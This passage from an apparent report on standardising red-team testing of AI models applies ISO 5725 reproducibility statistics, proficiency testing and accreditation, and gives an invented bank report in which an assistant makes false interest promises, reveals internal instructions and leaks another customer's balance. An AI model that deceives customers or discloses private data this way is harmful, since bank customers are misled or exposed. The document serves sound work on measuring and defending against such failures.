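Each laboratory's two results are roughly the same. To measure how much they differ, the committee squares the difference between each pair, adds up the squares to get 27, and divides by 12, twice the number of laboratories. This gives 2.25, and its square root, 1.5 points, is the within-laboratory standard deviation.

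The averages vary much more, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 36.9. About 1.1 of that comes from variation within laboratories, because each average is based on only two results. Subtracting it leaves 35.8, so the between-laboratory standard deviation is about 6 points.

A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory contains both kinds of variation:

combined standard deviation = √(1.5² + 6²) = about 6.2 points

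When a buyer compares two such results, both of them vary, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2. For the usual 95% level, the buyer also multiplies by 1.96:

1.96 × √2 × 6.2 = about 17 points

Single results from two laboratories must therefore differ by about 17 points before the difference is good evidence that the products differ. Laboratories 2 and 4 tested the same assistant, but laboratory 2's first result was 28% and laboratory 4's was 11%.

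If one laboratory tests both products, the limit is only 1.96 × √2 × 1.5, or about 4 points. A bank choosing between two assistants should therefore send both to the same laboratory, as long as that laboratory isn't unusually good at attacking one of them.

Even if more attempts removed all the variation within laboratories, the limit for two laboratories would still be almost 17 points, so the committee would need to find out why the laboratories disagree. It could send all six the same recorded replies to judge. If their counts differed as widely as before, the judging would be the likely cause. If the counts agreed, the committee should look at the attacks and the system settings.

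### How well ISO 5725 fits red teaming

These methods come from fields such as chemistry, and red teaming fits some of their assumptions badly. ISO limits the series to measurements on a continuous scale and assumes that every laboratory measures an identical item in exactly the same way. A rate based on hundreds of goals is close enough to continuous, but a single pass or fail is not. An identical item is harder to guarantee because a developer may update a hosted model halfway through the trial. Specialists who adapt their attacks also work differently from one another, so the calculation suits only the common part of the test.

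Part 2 of the series, which ISO reissued in December 2025, describes the basic experiment. Each laboratory produces the same number of results on the same test samples. According to ISO, the method is for procedures that several laboratories already use regularly and whose results are roughly normally distributed. Laboratories would therefore have to use a draft protocol for some time before the main trial. Rates near zero would also need different statistics, because they cannot vary much downward.

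The trial should include several assistants of different strengths, because laboratories that agree about a weak one may disagree about a strong one. *Validation protocol of analytical methods*, written for wine laboratories by the intergovernmental wine organisation OIV, normally requires at least five test materials for one type of substance. Testing five assistants twice each in six laboratories would take 60 tests. At Forrester's estimate of $25,000 for a basic automated test, the trial would cost $1.5 million, and a public body would probably have to help pay for it.

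Even then, six laboratories are too few to measure the disagreement precisely. In the invented trial, the 95% interval for the between-laboratory standard deviation runs from about 4 to 15 points. With 30 laboratories and the same observed spread, it would be roughly 5 to 8.

The committee should publish the spread of results with the method, including results from laboratories that disagreed with the rest. In red teaming, an unusually high result may come from the best attackers rather than from an error, so somebody should read the records before excluding it. Agreement among the laboratories does not prove that they are right, because all six could miss the same weakness and there is no accepted true value to compare their results with.

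Buyers and sellers can then use the limits in contracts. The version of part 6 adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2003) gives a standard way to calculate the limits, partly to make commercial transactions easier. For example, the bank and a supplier could agree not to dispute a gap of less than 17 points between their two laboratories' results.

### Testing and accrediting the testers

A trial of this kind tests the method, while proficiency testing uses a similar arrangement to test the laboratories. An organiser sends the same item to every laboratory and compares each result with an assigned value, which may come from expert laboratories or from the participants' own results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics.

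A common score is the z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

If the assigned rate is 20% and the standard deviation is 6 points, a laboratory that reports 5% scores −2.5. By convention, a score more than 2 from zero is a warning, and a score 3 or more from zero requires action.

This system needs to change for red teaming. A chemistry laboratory that reports too much lead has made a mistake, but a red team that breaks an assistant unusually often may simply be more skilled. If the assigned value came from a group of weak testers, the best of them would get a poor z-score.

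The organiser can avoid this by testing judging and attacking separately. It can test judging by sending recorded replies that experts have labelled, where a laboratory can err by passing a bad reply or failing an acceptable one. It can test attacking by sending a system with planted faults and counting how many each laboratory finds. Laboratories may also assign their best people to a test they recognise, so the organiser should disguise some rounds as ordinary customer orders.

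Next, an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, sends assessors to check a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. They examine whether its staff are competent and impartial, whether its methods work and whether it keeps proper records. They also review its results in proficiency tests. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test listed in its scope, so being accredited to test websites does not show that a laboratory can red team an AI assistant.

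A laboratory can also be accredited for its own method if it can demonstrate that the method works. The common protocol therefore has to come first, because without it two accredited laboratories could report rates that nobody can compare.

Accreditation costs money and may push small specialist teams and independent researchers out of the market. A standard could limit the official rate to accredited laboratories and still accept findings from anyone, as long as the bank can reproduce them.

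### A specimen report

After these steps, the bank might receive a one-page report like this invented one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Bank assistant, version 2.3, with its live settings, filters and tools; tested 3–14 May |
| Threat model | Fraudster with an ordinary customer login and no inside knowledge |
| Goals and attempts | 200 goals from version 3 of the reference dataset; ten attempts at each, every one a new conversation of up to five messages |
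| One-try rate | 3.2%, averaged over all attempts (64 of 2,000); 95% interval about 1% to 5% |
| Best-of-10 rate | 9% (18 of 200 goals); 95% interval about 6% to 14% |
| Judging | People confirmed 64 of 70 replies flagged by the judge and found no successes in 300 of the other 1,930; up to 17 could remain |
| What succeeded | False promises about interest, 11 goals; internal instructions revealed, 6; another customer's balance revealed, 1 |
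| Most serious finding | The balance leak, in 2 of 10 attempts; could affect any customer; unrepaired |
| Adaptive testing | Two specialists, 40 hours in total; three further weaknesses, listed separately |
| Not tested | Uploaded documents; Polish |
| Containment | Copy of the system with invented customers; no outside connections; escape check passed |
| Comparing results | Differences below about 17 points between laboratories, or 4 within one, are weak evidence of a real difference |
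| Expires | On any change to the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions, or after six months |

The form has no overall grade. The security manager can see that most of the successes were false promises, but the single leaked balance needs attention first. She can also see that the test did not cover Polish customers. An appendix would hold the results for each goal and the other details needed to repeat the test.

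The report's intervals cover the choice of goals and the randomness of the replies but not differences between laboratories, so the form gives those separately. A rival product that scored 20% at another laboratory would not clearly be worse than the bank's.

### Three designs for a standard

A committee could stop at a process standard, continue to a common metric, or add a threshold.

| Design | What it fixes | What the bank learns | Main weakness |
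|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard | Steps, records and containment | The vendor did the required work | Vendors can all conform and still report rates that mean different things |
| Common metric without a threshold | Also the quantity, protocol and report form | How its assistant compares with others, within the published spread | The bank must decide what rate is acceptable |
| Common metric with a threshold | Also a maximum rate | Whether the assistant met the limit | Companies may aim for the limit instead of for safety |

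The committee could publish the process standard first, because it doesn't take a laboratory trial to show that testers should keep records and contain their tests. The best next goal is a common metric without a threshold. It would let buyers compare products and would produce the data needed to judge whether any threshold makes sense.

A threshold appeals to regulators because it gives a clear answer, but as ISO points out, random error alone can make a result differ from a specified value. Suppose the maximum permitted best-of-10 rate is 10% and single results have a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, as in the invented trial. An assistant that averages 16% across laboratories would pass at about one laboratory in six. If its developer tried six laboratories and published only the best result, the assistant would have about a 66% chance of passing.

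The regulator could ask for results far enough below 10% to allow for this error. To be 95% confident with one result, it would have to require a rate of about −0.2%, which is impossible. If it averaged results from four laboratories, the limit would be about 5%. The spread may be smaller for strong assistants, but the committee would have to measure it before setting the limit. Developers should also have to register every official test in advance, so that they cannot hide failures.

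A threshold works better for a few serious harms. The standard could fail any assistant that reveals another customer's real balance even once. This rule gives developers an incentive to hire weak testers, so the standard would also need to require a minimum amount of testing by an accredited laboratory.

The committee can calculate how often a given limit would produce wrong decisions, but regulators, or a buyer writing a contract, should decide how much harm is acceptable. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have given the state more of this role by having it publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements. The final law does not include this standard.

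### Revision, capture and cost

Formal standards change slowly. ISO published the first edition of part 1 of ISO 5725 in 1994 and the second in 2023. Statistical definitions can last that long, but a list of attacks may be out of date within months. The committee should put the definitions and calculations in the standard and leave the attacks, goals and judge to a separate, numbered test package. An expert group could then replace the package several times a year without revising the standard. Each new package would need at least a small trial, because a new judge could change how much results vary between laboratories.

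Large companies can influence the result because they can afford to send people to every meeting. A developer may favour goals that its own model handles well, while a vendor may want the protocol to require its software. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors will notice if a rule favours one of them, but they may all prefer an easy test. The committee could limit the number of votes held by any one industry, publish members' interests and pay the expenses of consumer groups and small firms. It should also avoid requiring any tool that only one company sells.

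The cost of repeated testing is a problem for small firms. If the bank's supplier updates its assistant every three months and each update needs a $25,000 test, the supplier will spend $100,000 a year. Illinois avoids this by covering only very large developers, but a bank could still require the tests in its contracts. To reduce the cost, a small firm could reuse the model developer's results and pay only to test what it has added, such as its own tools and permissions. The standards body could also offer a free practice set. SB 813 directs the state agency to accept existing audits where practical, so that companies do not pay twice for similar work.

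Updates also make results expire. A developer will want to treat most changes as minor, and Illinois lets large developers describe their own way of deciding when a modification is substantial. A standard could list the changes that end a result's validity, as the specimen report does, and allow a shorter test to restore it. For this test, the same laboratory would rerun the common part on the new version. If the best-of-10 rate rose by more than 4 points, or a serious new failure appeared, the assistant would need a full test.

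This shorter test would miss a new weakness that the common attacks do not trigger, so a new tool or permission should always lead to fresh adaptive testing. A supplier can also update a hosted model without telling the bank. The contract should require notice, and the bank can run a small set of its own cases every week to detect unannounced changes.
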